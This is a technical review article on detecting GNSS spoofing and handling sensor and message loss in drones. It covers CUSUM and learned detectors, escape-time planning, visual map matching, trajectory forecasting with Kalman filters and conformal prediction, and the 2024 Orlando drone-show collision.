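The detector raises an alarm when the running total T exceeds c/(1 − δ), where c is a limit that a single normal reading exceeds 1% of the time. In a simulation with δ = 0.15, it detected the false position immediately. The total smooths out random noise, but a larger δ, which gives it a longer memory, also raises the alarm limit. On average, a steady offset therefore triggers the alarm only if its normalised square exceeds c, as in a test of single readings, so slow errors can still go undetected.

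A drone can detect a drifting false GNSS position by comparing it with visual-inertial odometry (VIO), which uses a camera and inertial sensors to measure velocity without GNSS. If the false position drifts at 0.5 m/s and VIO measures velocity with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, the GNSS and VIO velocities differ by five standard deviations. Slower false drift is harder to detect because VIO drifts too. With a drift of 1% of the distance flown, VIO can't reliably reveal a position error below 100 m after 10 km, or below 10 km after 1,000 km. Cross-checking therefore limits how far a false signal can lead the drone off course, but the limit grows with the distance flown. Some of the Ukrainian drones were heading for targets up to 1,000 km from Ukraine, according to Military Times.

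The comparison must also use an estimate that GNSS has not influenced. If one filter uses satellite positions to correct its velocity and sensor offsets, a false position can gradually make the other sensors appear to agree with it. Wan, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Constrained Control Framework for UAVs in GPS Denied Environment*, therefore run a second estimator without GPS. A learned inertial estimator could serve as the second estimator on familiar flights, but its errors may grow without warning on unfamiliar ones, including the manoeuvres a drone makes when something has gone wrong.

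Some receivers check whether signals are genuine before calculating a position. Genuine signals arrive from satellites spread across the sky, while false ones usually come from a single direction, and a receiver with several antennas can measure the difference. Wan and colleagues note that this method requires different hardware or changes to low-level software, and assumes the attacker transmits from one antenna. Researchers have also trained neural networks to recognise false position data.

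### How long a drone can fly on drifting sensors

A drone that detects spoofing can stop using GNSS, but its position estimate then drifts as it would under jamming. Yoon and colleagues proved for their linear model that the covariance grows without limit when the drone has only an IMU. Their result extends to other sensors that measure only changes in position, including VIO.

They define the escape time as the time after detection until the error may exceed a tolerable size ζ at a chosen confidence level. In the simplest case, where each update adds the same variance q, the number of updates is at least

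k = (ζ²/c − P₀)/q

Here P₀ is the variance at detection and c depends on the confidence level. For two position coordinates and 99% confidence, c is 9.21. With a P₀ of 0.1 m² and 0.01 m² added at each update, the drone has about 88 updates if the tolerable error is 3 m and about 381 if it is 6 m.

With an IMU alone, the error grows faster because every velocity error keeps adding to the position error. In the simulation, with 100 updates a second and a tolerable error of 2 units, the escape time was 290 updates, or 2.9 seconds. The general formula, which the drone's designers can apply before a flight, guaranteed an escape time of at least 257 updates.

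Wan and colleagues use the escape time to plan the drone's next move:

1. The detector finds that GPS is false, and the controller switches to the estimate without GPS.
2. The drone estimates the transmitter's location and power from changes in signal strength along its path.
3. It calculates the escape time from the expected growth of its covariance.
4. A controller plans a route that leaves the affected area within that time and otherwise stays as close as possible to the route to the goal.

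In their main simulation, the escape time was 12.5 seconds and the drone's top speed was 5 units per second. The drone left an affected area with a radius of 30 units in time, as it did in tests with radii from 10 to 70 units. In another test, the spoofing began when the drone was already close to the transmitter, and no route could meet the deadline. The controller then used a version of the plan that penalises lateness instead of forbidding it, and the drone left 1.1 seconds late. Neither framework has a learned component, and both teams tested theirs only in simulation.

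The escape time is useful because it gives the drone a deadline, but it depends on assumptions that may not hold in real flights. It assumes that the position estimate is still accurate when interference is detected. If a slow false signal has already moved the estimate by 20 m, the error exceeds the tolerable limit before the escape time begins. The model also treats sensor errors as random and independent, but a constant attitude error of one degree would cause 3 m of position error in about six seconds, half the calculated escape time if the simulation's units are metres. Even within the model, 12.5 seconds looks too long, because the random disturbances that Wan and colleagues list would by then give each position coordinate a standard deviation of at least 3.5 units, above the tolerable error of 3.

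Leaving the area is also realistic only if the area is small. A drone flying at 50 m/s would need two and a half hours to cross 450 km. The method also searches for one transmitter, while Lithuania's regulator counted 36 antennas. Yoon and colleagues also suggest landing before the deadline, which would be better for a small drone in interference on that scale if it has a safe place to land.

### Finding an absolute position without satellites

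To keep flying, the drone needs a source of absolute position that the interference can't affect. The mapped gates provided one for the racing drones, but only over short distances. MonoRace's fastest run was less than 500 m long.

Over open country, a drone can compare its camera images with stored aerial or satellite pictures. A neural network converts the current image and each stored picture into a list of numbers. It is trained to produce similar lists for views of the same place, even in different light. The drone searches the part of the map around its predicted position for the closest match and passes that location to the filter as a measurement. This works without radio signals, and unlike VIO, it doesn't accumulate error with distance.

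Matching camera images to a map can fail over open water, snow and unbroken forest, which have few distinctive features, or when darkness or low cloud hides the ground. The map may also be out of date or show the wrong season. Rows of similar fields or houses are more dangerous than a blank view because they can produce a clear match in the wrong place. The filter then receives a plausible false position, much as it does under spoofing, even without an attacker.

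A false satellite position can also make the map search fail. Suppose the drone searches within 1 km of its estimated position, but spoofing has already moved that estimate by 5 km. The correct picture is not among the candidates, so the network returns the best match among the wrong ones. The drone therefore needs to reject matches below a minimum quality and widen the search area when matches fail. However, a wider area includes more places that look alike. Several matches in a row that fit the motion measured by VIO are better evidence than one good match, since false matches are unlikely to move across the map at the drone's speed and in its direction.

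## Detecting false position data with learned models

A drone that can find its position by camera still has to detect when its satellite position is false. The checks described so far compare each satellite position with the filter's prediction or with a second sensor. Several research groups now use neural networks to detect false positions. They usually train the network on normal flight and raise an alarm when the reported flight looks different.

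### Comparing the reported path with a forecast

At the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-based trajectory anomaly detection in UAV system with GPS spoofing attack*, built a detector around a forecast of the drone's path. Detectors of this type work in four steps:

1. The drone keeps a record of its motion over the last few seconds.
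2. A network uses this record to forecast where the drone will be next. The Beijing system uses a stacked long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a recurrent network with several layers.
3. As the satellite receiver reports new positions, the software measures the gap between them and the forecast.
4. A decision rule raises an alarm if the gap is too large or lasts too long. Huang and colleagues use a vote among several models.

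Forecasting several seconds ahead makes a slowly growing position error easier to detect. If a false position drifts at 0.5 m/s and the receiver reports five times a second, the error grows by only 0.1 m between readings but by 2.5 m over a five-second forecast. The forecast also becomes less accurate the further ahead it reaches, so a longer forecast helps only if the false drift grows faster than the forecast's own error.

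The forecast has a more serious weakness if its input includes satellite positions. Once the drift has lasted longer than the record in step 1, every position in the record is false. A steady drift then looks like steady motion, and the network forecasts more of it, so the gap is clearest when the false signal begins. Inputs that the signal can't change, such as gyroscope readings, help only if they contradict the false motion.

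Huang and colleagues tested their system on random three-dimensional flights in simulation, with real autopilot software in the loop. The system was 98.4% accurate and detected 98.8% of the anomalies. Compared with an LSTM that classifies the data directly, it cut the average time between the start of an attack and its detection by 24.4%, and the average distance by 19.5%.

The reported accuracy of 98.4%, recall of 98.8% and F1 score of 0.983 also imply that a little under half of the test samples were attacks and that about 2% of the normal samples caused false alarms. (Recall is the share of attacks detected, and F1 is a type of average of recall and precision, the share of alarms that are real.) A 2% false-alarm rate barely affects accuracy when half the samples are attacks, but it matters a great deal in ordinary flying, where almost none are.

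### Adding up small gaps with CUSUM

The decision rule in step 4 doesn't have to be learned. An innovation gate judges each reading separately and forgets it. The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, define it as

S_new = max(0, S_old + z − b)

where z is the normalised square of the latest innovation and b is a fixed allowance. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ, then starts again from zero. In normal flight, z averages 1 for each measured quantity, so b must be larger than that or the total will climb until it causes a false alarm. The designer chooses b first, then sets τ to give an acceptable false-alarm rate.

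The table shows how both rules respond to a steady offset in the innovation of a single measured quantity, with b = 1.5 and τ = 20. The offset is in standard deviations of the innovation.

| Steady offset | Readings rejected by a three-sigma gate | Average change in the CUSUM total per reading | Readings needed to reach the threshold at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | −0.5 | Only noise can trigger an alarm |
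| 0.5 | 0.6% | −0.25 | Only noise can trigger an alarm |
| 1 | 2.3% | +0.5 | 40 |
| 2 | 16% | +3.5 | 6 |

An offset of one standard deviation passes the gate 98% of the time, and the occasional rejections look like slightly worse noise. CUSUM detects this offset after about 40 readings, or eight seconds at five readings a second. The fading total that Yoon and colleagues used is less sensitive and needs an offset of around 2.5 standard deviations. It levels off because it loses a fixed percentage at each step, while the CUSUM total keeps growing as long as z averages more than b.

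Offsets below about 0.7 standard deviations go undetected at this setting, and a slow drift can easily stay under that limit. In the earlier example of a sensor that drifts by 0.1 m per update, the steady innovation was 0.2 m against a standard deviation of 1.4 m, which raises the average of z only from 1 to 1.02. To detect this drift, b would have to lie between 1 and 1.02. The total would then often rise from noise alone, so the threshold would have to be very high and detection would be very slow.

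Murguia and Ruths also calculated how far false data could push a system without triggering an alarm from CUSUM or from a single-reading test, with both tuned to a similar sensitivity. The false data could not push the system as far when CUSUM was used. Their analysis covers linear systems, with a simulated chemical reactor as the example, so the size of the difference may not be the same for a drone.

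### SAVIOR: a physical model with fitted parameters

CUSUM can only be as good as the prediction it receives. *SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) comb ines it with the standard equations of quadcopter motion, which relate the rotor speeds to the drone's acceleration and rotation. The researchers fitted the equations to recorded flights, once for each drone, to estimate the few numbers that differ between drones, such as mass, moments of inertia and the thrust each rotor produces. SAVIOR therefore learns these parameters from data, but not the equations themselves, and it uses no neural network. An EKF uses the fitted equations to predict each sensor reading, and a separate CUSUM total for each sensor adds up the differences between the predicted and actual readings.

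SAVIOR detected nearly all false readings on the drone with a false-alarm rate below 2%. An earlier detector, which used a linear model and added up errors over three-second windows, caught almost all of them only when its false-alarm rate rose to about 40%. The earlier detector needed a higher threshold because its linear model made larger prediction errors, and it reset its error total at the end of each window.

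Simple attacks, such as adding a constant offset, may underestimate what an adversary would do, so Quinonez and colleagues also tested false data that stays just below the alarm threshold. Detection rates are useless here because such data is designed never to cause an alarm. Instead, the researchers measured how far the drone moved off course in 35 seconds and plotted this against the average time between false alarms. This is a better measure of safety than accuracy because it shows how much harm remains possible when the detector fails. In one simulation, 20 seconds of false altitude data made the drone crash, and the earlier detector raised no alarm. With SAVIOR, the false data had to be so small to avoid an alarm that the altitude changed only slightly, and the drone recovered when the attack ended.

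Wind is SAVIOR's main weakness. The controller tilts the drone to resist a gust, but the model doesn't account for wind, so it predicts that the tilt will move the drone sideways. In simulations, gusts caused false alarms, which stopped when the researchers added a wind sensor and included its readings in the model. They couldn't check this fix on their real drone because there was little wind during those tests. SAVIOR used only about 5% of the real drone's processor time.

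Quinonez and colleagues argue against using a neural network for the prediction. A network might learn behaviour that no real drone has, and engineers would find it hard to trace an alarm to a cause. With equations, they can see which physical relationship has failed.

### Do neural networks detect more?

The argument for neural networks is that sensor noise is rarely as simple as the noise models behind CUSUM thresholds. In *Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a hand-written EKF for prediction and trained a network only to detect attacks from the innovations. Their detector, QUADFormer, is a transformer, a network that compares every point in a sequence with every other. They tested it against older methods on two drone models, with two types of non-Gaussian noise and two types of attack. All the detectors received innovations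 from the same kind of filter.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 0.69–0.75 | 0.58–0.76 | 0.64–0.76 |
| Support vector machine | 0.75–0.94 | 0.61–0.82 | 0.72–0.85 |
| LSTM | 0.78–0.90 | 0.74–0.86 | 0.81–0.85 |
| QUADFormer | 0.89–0.92 | 0.93–0.97 | 0.91–0.94 |

On these data, CUSUM missed between a quarter and two-fifths of the attacked samples, and QUADFormer missed fewer than one in ten. The difference depends partly on how well the researchers tuned CUSUM. A threshold calculated for normally distributed noise will be wrong for other noise, but engineers can correct it using recorded flights. Wang and colleagues object that changing conditions would require frequent recalibration. A trained network may need retraining for the same reason, and their comparison doesn't include noise absent from the network's training data.

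CUSUM's weak scores here don't contradict its near-perfect results in SAVIOR, because the two studies used different drone models, noise and attacks. Together, they suggest that a good prediction and a threshold suited to the noise matter more than whether the final judgement is learned. Comparing a well-tuned SAVIOR with QUADFormer on the same flights would help settle the question, but nobody has done this yet.

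Detection performance also depends on the type of error. Chen, Zhou and Xue (2026), in *Time series data-driven UAV sensor attack detection*, report an F1 score of up to 99.71% for constant offsets on a quadrotor. Their network-based detector needed 39 time steps to detect slow drift, compared with 119 for traditional methods. If the drift is steady, the error at detection is about a third as large. A detector's score on constant offsets is therefore a poor guide to how far a gradual error will take the drone before it is detected.

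### Watching the drone's expectation of success

Panda and Guo (2025), in *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, look for the effects of a false position in the drone's decision-making software. They trained a simulated drone to fly to a goal and avoid a moving obstacle using reinforcement learning, in which a network improves its decisions through rewards and penalties. A second network, the critic, learned to estimate the total reward still to come. This estimate rose towards zero as a normal flight approached its goal, but stayed low when a false position gradually shifted the reported path.

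The detector monitors the critic's estimates for a change in their pattern. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible run length, which is the number of steps since the last change. A new estimate that fits the recent average makes long run lengths more likely, and one that doesn't fit makes a recent change more likely. The detector raises an alarm when the most probable run length falls below a set limit.

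Panda and Guo report that the method was almost always correct in 20 test flights. An LSTM-based detector caused more false alarms, while simple signal thresholds and a statistical test related to CUSUM missed more attacks. But 20 flights are too few to measure a low false-alarm rate. Even if there were no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 14% of flights, with 95% confidence.

The critic also cannot independently check the drone's position, because its inputs include the same satellite position. It can detect a false position that makes the flight appear to go badly. If the false position shows normal progress towards the goal, the critic's estimate should look normal too, wherever the drone is. A difficult obstacle could also lower the estimate when the satellite position is correct. The method may therefore be more useful as a general warning that a flight is going wrong than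 as a test for spoofing.

### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose a fleet of drones encounters one spoofing attack in every 1,000 flight hours. Its detector makes one decision a minute, always detects the attack, and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of normal minutes. There are 60,000 minutes in 1,000 hours, so the detector produces about 60 false alarms for each real one. Any given alarm therefore has about a 1.6% chance of being real.

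At the 2% false-alarm rate implied by Huang and colleagues' results, a detector that makes one decision per minute would raise about 1,200 false alarms in 60,000 minutes of flight, more than one per hour. A detector that makes a decision every second would have 60 times as many chances to be wrong. Accuracy is a misleading measure here, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be correct in 59,999 of the 60,000 minutes, an accuracy of 99.998%.

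To get only one false alarm for each real attack, the fleet would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.0017%. It could get closer to this rate by waiting for two alarms in a row. Two in a row would happen by chance only about once in 17,000 flight hours if false alarms were independent, but a gust or an unusual manoeuvre can last several minutes and cause a series of them, so the real improvement would be smaller. The extra minute of waiting also lets a false position that drifts at 0.5 m/s move the drone another 30 m.

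The right threshold also depends on where the drone is flying. Near a conflict zone with one attack every ten flight hours, 62% of the alarms from the same 0.1% detector would be real.

Sixty false alarms in 1,000 hours is about one every 17 hours. If each alarm makes the drone land immediately, the detector might cause more accidents than the spoofing would. That rate is tolerable if the drone only compares its position with camera images or slows down while it checks. A sensitive detector is therefore best used to start a second check, with drastic action reserved for cases where independent evidence also indicates spoofing.

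### What can still go undetected

In *Predictable by Design, Vulnerable by Nature*, Kim, Narendran and colleagues (2024) studied how far carefully chosen false data could move a drone without triggering an alarm. Their framework, REQUIEM, targets the hand-designed extended Kalman filter that most drones use. It produced deviations of tens of metres that standard detectors missed. The largest deviation missed by the SAVIOR detector was 2.5 m.

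Simpler false data, such as constant or slowly growing offsets, moved the simulated drone by less than 3 m under PX4's standard test, so an engineer who tested that detector only with such data would have badly underestimated the possible error. SAVIOR greatly reduced the deviation, but the remaining 2.5 m is about three times the typical horizontal standard deviation that PX4 lists for a satellite receiver. An error of that size might be harmless over an open field but dangerous beside a building. It is also only the largest deviation one group found, so another group could find a larger one.

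Kim and colleagues assume that the attacker can observe the estimator's inputs and outputs and change sensor data inside the aircraft, which requires access to the drone's software but not administrator rights. Their results therefore do not show what a distant radio transmitter can do. Their simulations had no wind, and they tested the real drone indoors, with a motion-capture system in place of the satellite receiver, so the study is stronger evidence about weaknesses in the software than about outdoor flight.

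The access assumptions show that the path from the sensors to the calculations needs better protection. Manufacturers can run critical calculations in a protected area of the processor, or run them three times and compare the results, but neither measure protects sensor data in transit. The flight software should therefore check that each message comes from the right sensor and hasn't changed on the way, and should prevent other programs from impersonating a sensor.

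The detector needs the same protection. Quinonez and colleagues designed SAVIOR to detect interference from outside the aircraft. They say that if other software on board might be compromised, SAVIOR would have to read each sensor directly and be the only program that can command the rotors. Otherwise, an intruder could change the data before they reach SAVIOR, or bypass the detector.

Even a well-protected detector misses some errors, because any threshold high enough to tolerate ordinary noise also lets through some false data of the same size. SAVIOR reduced this undetected error with a better prediction and a longer memory. But Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2024), in *Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, proved that for a drone with only GPS and an IMU, undetected deviation can in theory grow without limit under any detector, if the drone's control system meets a certain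 stability condition. This is compatible with SAVIOR's small deviations, which the researchers measured over short periods, because a detector can slow the growth of an error without stopping it.

A drone can firmly limit its total error only by using information that the false signal can't influence, such as a recognised landmark. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) warns that false positions resembling natural GPS drift can stay below detection thresholds. To make signals harder to fake, it recommends research on cryptographic authentication cheap enough for consumer drones. It also suggests that groups of drones compare their observations. Drones that fly close together may all receive the same false signal, a common-cause failure, so they would also need to measure the distances between them by camera or radio.

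Designers can account for the remaining error when they plan routes. If tests show that 2.5 m of deviation can go undetected, the drone should stay at least 2.5 m farther from obstacles than its margin for ordinary navigation error requires.

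## Missing messages and the prediction of other drones' paths

Extra distance protects a drone from buildings and masts because they don't move, but other aircraft do. A drone or traffic system can locate them only through messages and sensor readings, which may arrive late or not at all. Until new data arrives, it has to rely on a trajectory predictor, a model that forecasts where an aircraft will be over the next few seconds. The simplest predictor assumes that the aircraft keeps its last known velocity, while a learned one uses patterns in recorded flights.

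### Three kinds of loss

The command link carries the operator's instructions to the drone and telemetry back to the ground. The drone computes its state estimate on board, so losing the link doesn't degrade the estimate. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) lists hovering, returning home and a forced landing as typical responses to a lost link, depending on how the operator has configured the autopilot. Engineers usually program these responses by hand. Learned components are more likely to be in the radio system, where researchers have trained neural networks to recognise jamming.

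A drone can fail to return home for the same reason it lost its control link. Most small drones rely on GPS alone to navigate the return flight and to stay within the geofence, a virtual boundary they should not cross. Interference that blocks both the control link and GPS is therefore a common-cause failure, because it triggers the return and removes the position data the drone needs to carry it out.

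Losing a drone's position reports mainly affects other aircraft. In the United States, small drones broadcast their identity, position, velocity and altitude at regular intervals through a system called Remote ID. Planned traffic-management services would collect these broadcasts and share them between operators. When reports stop, a service has only the last report and a forecast, which may come from a learned trajectory predictor. Reports that arrive on time may also be wrong, because they repeat any error in the sender's state estimate and because Remote ID is, according to Sharifi and colleagues, highly unsecured.

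Ground tracking data come from radar, which measures a drone's position directly and so works even if the drone broadcasts nothing. When a building blocks the radar's view or the radar is scanning elsewhere, the tracker "coasts", predicting the drone's position from its motion model alone. A neural network can replace the motion model or set the uncertainty.

Losing one type of message can make losing another more dangerous. Suppose a drone loses its command link and brakes at 2 m/s² to hover, while a traffic system that has stopped receiving the drone's reports predicts that it will continue at constant speed. After three seconds, the drone is 9 m behind its predicted position.

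### How fast a forecast goes wrong

If a forecast assumes constant velocity and the aircraft accelerates at a steady rate a, the position error after t seconds is ½·a·t². An acceleration of 2 m/s² is not unusual, since a drone flying at 15 m/s needs that much to follow a curve with a radius of 112 m.

A tracker can allow for such manoeuvres by adding uncertainty at each prediction. One common model assumes a new, independent random acceleration in every time step. If its standard deviation is σ and each step lasts Δt, the position variance after n steps is

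σ²·Δt⁴·(n³/3 − n/12)

The table compares this variance with the error from a steady acceleration, using σ = 2 m/s² and Δt = 0.1 s. It assumes that the last message gave the position and velocity exactly.

| Time since last message | Error from a steady 2 m/s² | Stated standard deviation | Error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.25 m | 0.13 m | 1.9 |
| 1 s | 1 m | 0.36 m | 2.7 |
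| 3 s | 9 m | 1.9 m | 4.7 |
| 5 s | 25 m | 4.1 m | 6.1 |

While messages from another drone are missing, the tracker badly underestimates the error in its predicted path, even though it models accelerations of the right size. The model has them change direction at random and partly cancel, but in a real turn or braking manoeuvre they act in the same direction for several seconds. When a correct reading arrives, an innovation gate, which rejects readings too far from the prediction, may discard it.

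Late messages cause similar errors. If a report is one second old when it arrives, the predictor must forecast one second ahead just to estimate where the other drone is now.

### A neural network as the motion model

A learned motion model could reduce these errors if it detected the start of a turn. *Neural Aided Kalman Filtering for UAV State Estimation in Degraded Sensing Environments* (Gupta and Guven, 2026) tests such a model on radar tracking of drones whose control inputs are unknown. Its Bayesian Neural Kalman Filter (BNKF) replaces the prediction step of a Kalman filter with a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight is a probability distribution instead of a fixed number.

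1. The network receives two successive radar readings and the standard deviations of the radar's errors. Each reading gives the drone's distance, the rate at which that distance is changing, and two angles.
2. The software runs the network 100 times, each time with weights drawn at random from their distributions.
3. The mean of the 100 outputs is the predicted position, and their spread supplies the covariance.
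4. A hand-written Kalman correction combines this prediction with the position that the radar measured.

The data came from more than 5,000 simulated flights, about 20 hours in total, with a simulated radar at a fixed location. Gupta and Guven used three noise levels, in which the standard deviation of the distance error was 1 m, 10 m or 100 m and the other errors grew in the same proportion. They also made versions of each flight that kept 100%, 75% or 50% of the readings. They used five-fold cross-validation, testing the network on each fifth of the data after training it on the other four.

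The table gives the average position errors. For comparison, the second column gives the calculated average distance error of a single radar reading without any filter. The last two columns give the average NEES, which should be 3 here and is higher for an overconfident filter.

| Noise level | Single reading | EKF | Unscented filter | Network alone | BNKF | NEES, EKF | NEES, BNKF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
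| Low | 0.8 m | 0.33 m | 0.33 m | 5.83 m | 1.05 m | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Medium | 8 m | 5.49 m | 5.80 m | 7.31 m | 4.92 m | 10.0 | 5.4 |
| High | 80 m | 35.2 m | 66.8 m | 13.1 m | 8.63 m | 9.4 | 5.7 |

With a good radar, BNKF did worse than both classical filters, and slightly worse than using the raw readings. Its prediction depends only on the latest two readings, so it can't average out noise over a long track as an EKF does. A version with a separate network for each axis reduced the error to 0.91 m, almost three times the EKF's. BNKF was about 10% more accurate than the EKF at medium noise, and its error was a quarter of the EKF's at high noise.

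The high-noise result looks too good to come from the radar data alone. Averaging two distance readings with a standard deviation of 100 m still leaves a typical error of 56 m, yet the network, which receives only those two readings, was off by 13 m. It had probably learned where the simulated flights usually take place relative to the radar. This helps when the radar monitors a fixed delivery route, but if an intruder flies elsewhere, the network might still place it in the usual flight area.

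The classical filters may also have been poorly tuned. At high noise, the unscented filter's error was nearly twice the EKF's, and the filter was hardly more accurate than a single reading. Gupta and Guven attribute this to keeping the settings for the motion model's uncertainty fixed. An engineer could have adjusted them for each noise level.

BNKF was less overconfident than the EKF at medium and high noise, but its NEES was still almost twice the ideal value. Two features of the design may explain this. The training loss combines the squared position error with a penalty that keeps the weight distributions close to a standard shape, but doesn't compare the estimated uncertainty with the actual error. The correction step also treats the prediction and the radar reading as independent, although the network has already used that reading to make its prediction.

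The experiment reveals little about missing messages. Gupta and Guven pool all three sampling rates and report the results by noise level. In their example of a high-noise flight with a quarter of the readings removed, BNKF's average error was 9 m and the classical filters' was over 30 m, but those figures are close to the averages for high noise in general. The network also needs a new reading before it can produce an estimate, so the experiment tests recovery after a gap but not forecasting during it. The listed inputs don't include the time between the two readings, so the network can't directly distinguish a short gap from a long one.

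Removing half the readings is also milder than many real losses. If each reading has an independent 50% chance of being lost, a sequence of ten readings will be lost entirely only about once in 1,000 times. A building or a jammer can block every reading for as long as it interferes with the signal.

### Correcting the stated uncertainty without a network

A tracker can become better calibrated without a better motion model. *Federated Calibration of Motion Uncertainty for UAV Tracking in Multi-Operator ISAC Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates mobile-phone base stations that also work as radars. Two network operators each track the same drone with an EKF that assumes nearly constant velocity. Each operator's filter coasts when none of that operator's stations can see the drone or when the gate rejects the reading.

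The only quantity fitted to data is the variance of the unmodelled acceleration, σ² in the formula above. Each operator replays its recorded radar data and finds the σ² that minimises the Gaussian loss described earlier, with the innovation in place of the true error, so it doesn't need to know the drone's true path. Each operator then shares its fitted value and the number of readings used to fit it, and a server combines these into one setting for all operators.

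The hand-tuned tracker used the same setting as in the table of forecast errors, 2 m/s² with a new random acceleration every 0.1 s. When the simulated drones departed strongly from constant velocity, its 95% regions contained the true position and velocity only 66.3% of the time. Calibration raised this to 90.4%, which is still about twice as many misses as the intended 5%. It also lowered the average NEES, divided by the number of state variables so that the ideal is 1, from 3.86 to 1.11.

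The calibration improved, but the position estimates did not become measurably more accurate. The improvement still matters for safety because a traffic system can use the larger uncertainty region to keep aircraft apart. The base stations also aim their radar power at the forecast position, so a region that is too small may concentrate the power in the wrong place and make the next reading noisier.

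Li and colleagues tested only ten simulated runs per condition, each with two held-out flights and eleven radar updates per flight. The updates for each flight span 1.1 seconds, so these results don't show whether the calibrated uncertainty would remain adequate through a gap of several seconds. Sharing one setting also worked badly when the operators saw very different kinds of flight. In those tests, one operator's drones typically had an acceleration variance about 27 times the other's, and locally fitted settings described the new data better than the shared one in all ten runs.

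Combining tracks from several operators can make the position estimate overconfident again. Suppose two trackers each report a position variance of 1 m². If their errors are independent, averaging the two positions gives a variance of 0.5 m². But both trackers started from the same initial estimate and use the same motion model, so their errors may be nearly identical, which would leave the true variance close to 1 m². Li and colleagues used a method called covariance intersection, which takes a weighted average of the inverse covariances and gives 1 m² in this example. In their tests, its variance estimates stayed conservative at every level of correlation, while those from the method that assumed independence became more overconfident as the correlation increased.

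### Conformal prediction

Both trackers derive their regions from a covariance that may be wrong. Conformal prediction sets the size of the region from past forecast errors instead. It works with any predictor, including a neural network that reports no uncertainty. With 99 calibration errors and a target of 95%, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take 99 flights that the predictor was not trained on. On each, forecast the position three seconds ahead and record the distance between the forecast and the true position.
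2. Sort the 99 distances and select number (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95, counting from the smallest.
3. Draw a circle with that radius around each new forecast.

Suppose the 95th distance is 9 m. If the new flight comes from the same conditions as the calibration flights, its error is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 errors. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case the true position is inside the circle. This holds for any network and any error distribution, provided the errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Ninety-nine forecasts from a single flight would not be exchangeable, because neighbouring forecasts share the same wind and manoeuvre.

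The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets and new flights. With only 99 errors, the coverage from any one calibration set typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points. A larger problem is that the average can hide poor coverage in dangerous cases. If 90% of flights are straight and the circle always contains them, it could miss half of the turning flights and still reach 95% overall. A correct forecast matters most for collision avoidance during turns. The number of calibration flights also limits the confidence level, because 99 errors can support at most 99%, and 99.9% requires at least 999.

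The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change. Suppose the horizontal errors follow a normal distribution, and a new operator's drones manoeuvre twice as hard, which doubles every error. The 9 m circle then contains the true position only 53% of the time. Packet loss can have a similar effect even if the drones fly as before. A circle calibrated on forecasts one second ahead is far too small when the last message is three seconds old, because a steady acceleration produces nine times as much error after three seconds as after one. Designers can reduce this problem by calibrating a separate radius for each message age.

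Adaptive versions of conformal prediction enlarge the prediction region after a miss and shrink it after a run of successes. They can follow gradual changes, but they cannot adjust while no reports arrive, because they rely on those reports to detect misses.

Tampering also voids the guarantee, because an adversary can choose errors that never appeared in the calibration data. If a traffic service calibrates its forecasts against later Remote ID reports, the guarantee applies to the drone's next reported position, not its actual position. A drone that has accepted a false satellite position will broadcast it, so its reports can stay inside the predicted circle while the drone itself is far outside. The service would need an independent measurement, such as radar, to detect the difference.

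### Wrong data before take-off: the Orlando drone show

On 21 December 2024, drones collided at a holiday light show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, and one of them hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery. The operator, Sky Elements, was using 500 drones of about 1 kg each. The NTSB published its final report in September 2026. Neither its preliminary report nor press accounts of the final one mention a learned component or a failed state estimate.

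According to the final report, as described in WFTV's *NTSB* (2026), the show's centre was entered in the software about 5 m from the intended location, and the heading was wrong by about 7 degrees. A heading error shifts distant points more, and 7 degrees moves a point 100 m away by 12 m. The misalignment brought the show about 18 m (59 feet) closer to the spectators. It also made the software assign drones to the wrong flight paths, so some crossed during take-off and collided. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the centre of the show over the launch site.

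Some data did not reach the drones before take-off. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, about five drones did not accept the launch data at first, and the crew worked on the Wi-Fi access points. All 500 drones were on the network about five minutes before the show. The crew restarted the fleet and removed two drones that still showed faults. Investigators later learned that the file with the final flight paths had never been sent. WFTV adds that when the crew adjusted the show's centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the update. The other two may be the two that the crew removed, in which case the missing update could not have caused a collision in the air.

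Nothing in these accounts suggests that a lost link caused the collisions in flight. The pilot kept monitoring the remaining drones by telemetry afterwards, which is evidence that the link to them worked. The Wi-Fi trouble may still have contributed by using up time. According to FOX 35's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026), the pilot told investigators that another five to ten minutes and one more run through the checklist might have prevented the crash.

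FOX 35 reports that the pilot lost control of 43 drones. The preliminary report counts about 43 recovered drones and another five believed to be in the lake, so the total may have been nearer 48. The pilot let the show continue because he judged that pausing it and bringing the drones back would be more dangerous, so the ability to send those commands was of limited use.

The geofence did not prevent the injury. It was too close to the audience, partly because the pilot's laptop still had the old fence buffer of 5 m. Sky Elements had reduced its standard buffer to 1 m twelve days before the show. The much larger error was that the whole show had moved. The drone that hit the boy reached 66 mph (106 km/h), fast enough to cover the extra 4 m of buffer in 0.14 seconds. Even a correctly placed fence can only trigger a response, and a drone whose motors stop at the boundary keeps moving as it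 falls.

In a UK accident involving the same model, by contrast, the planned path was right but the state estimate was wrong. The AAIB, the British air accident investigator, reports that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, gave one drone in a show false estimates of its position and altitude. The software calculated that the drone was descending and applied thrust, so the drone climbed to 196 m. Its motors cut out beyond the geofence, and it landed 50 m outside the area the organisers had kept clear of people.

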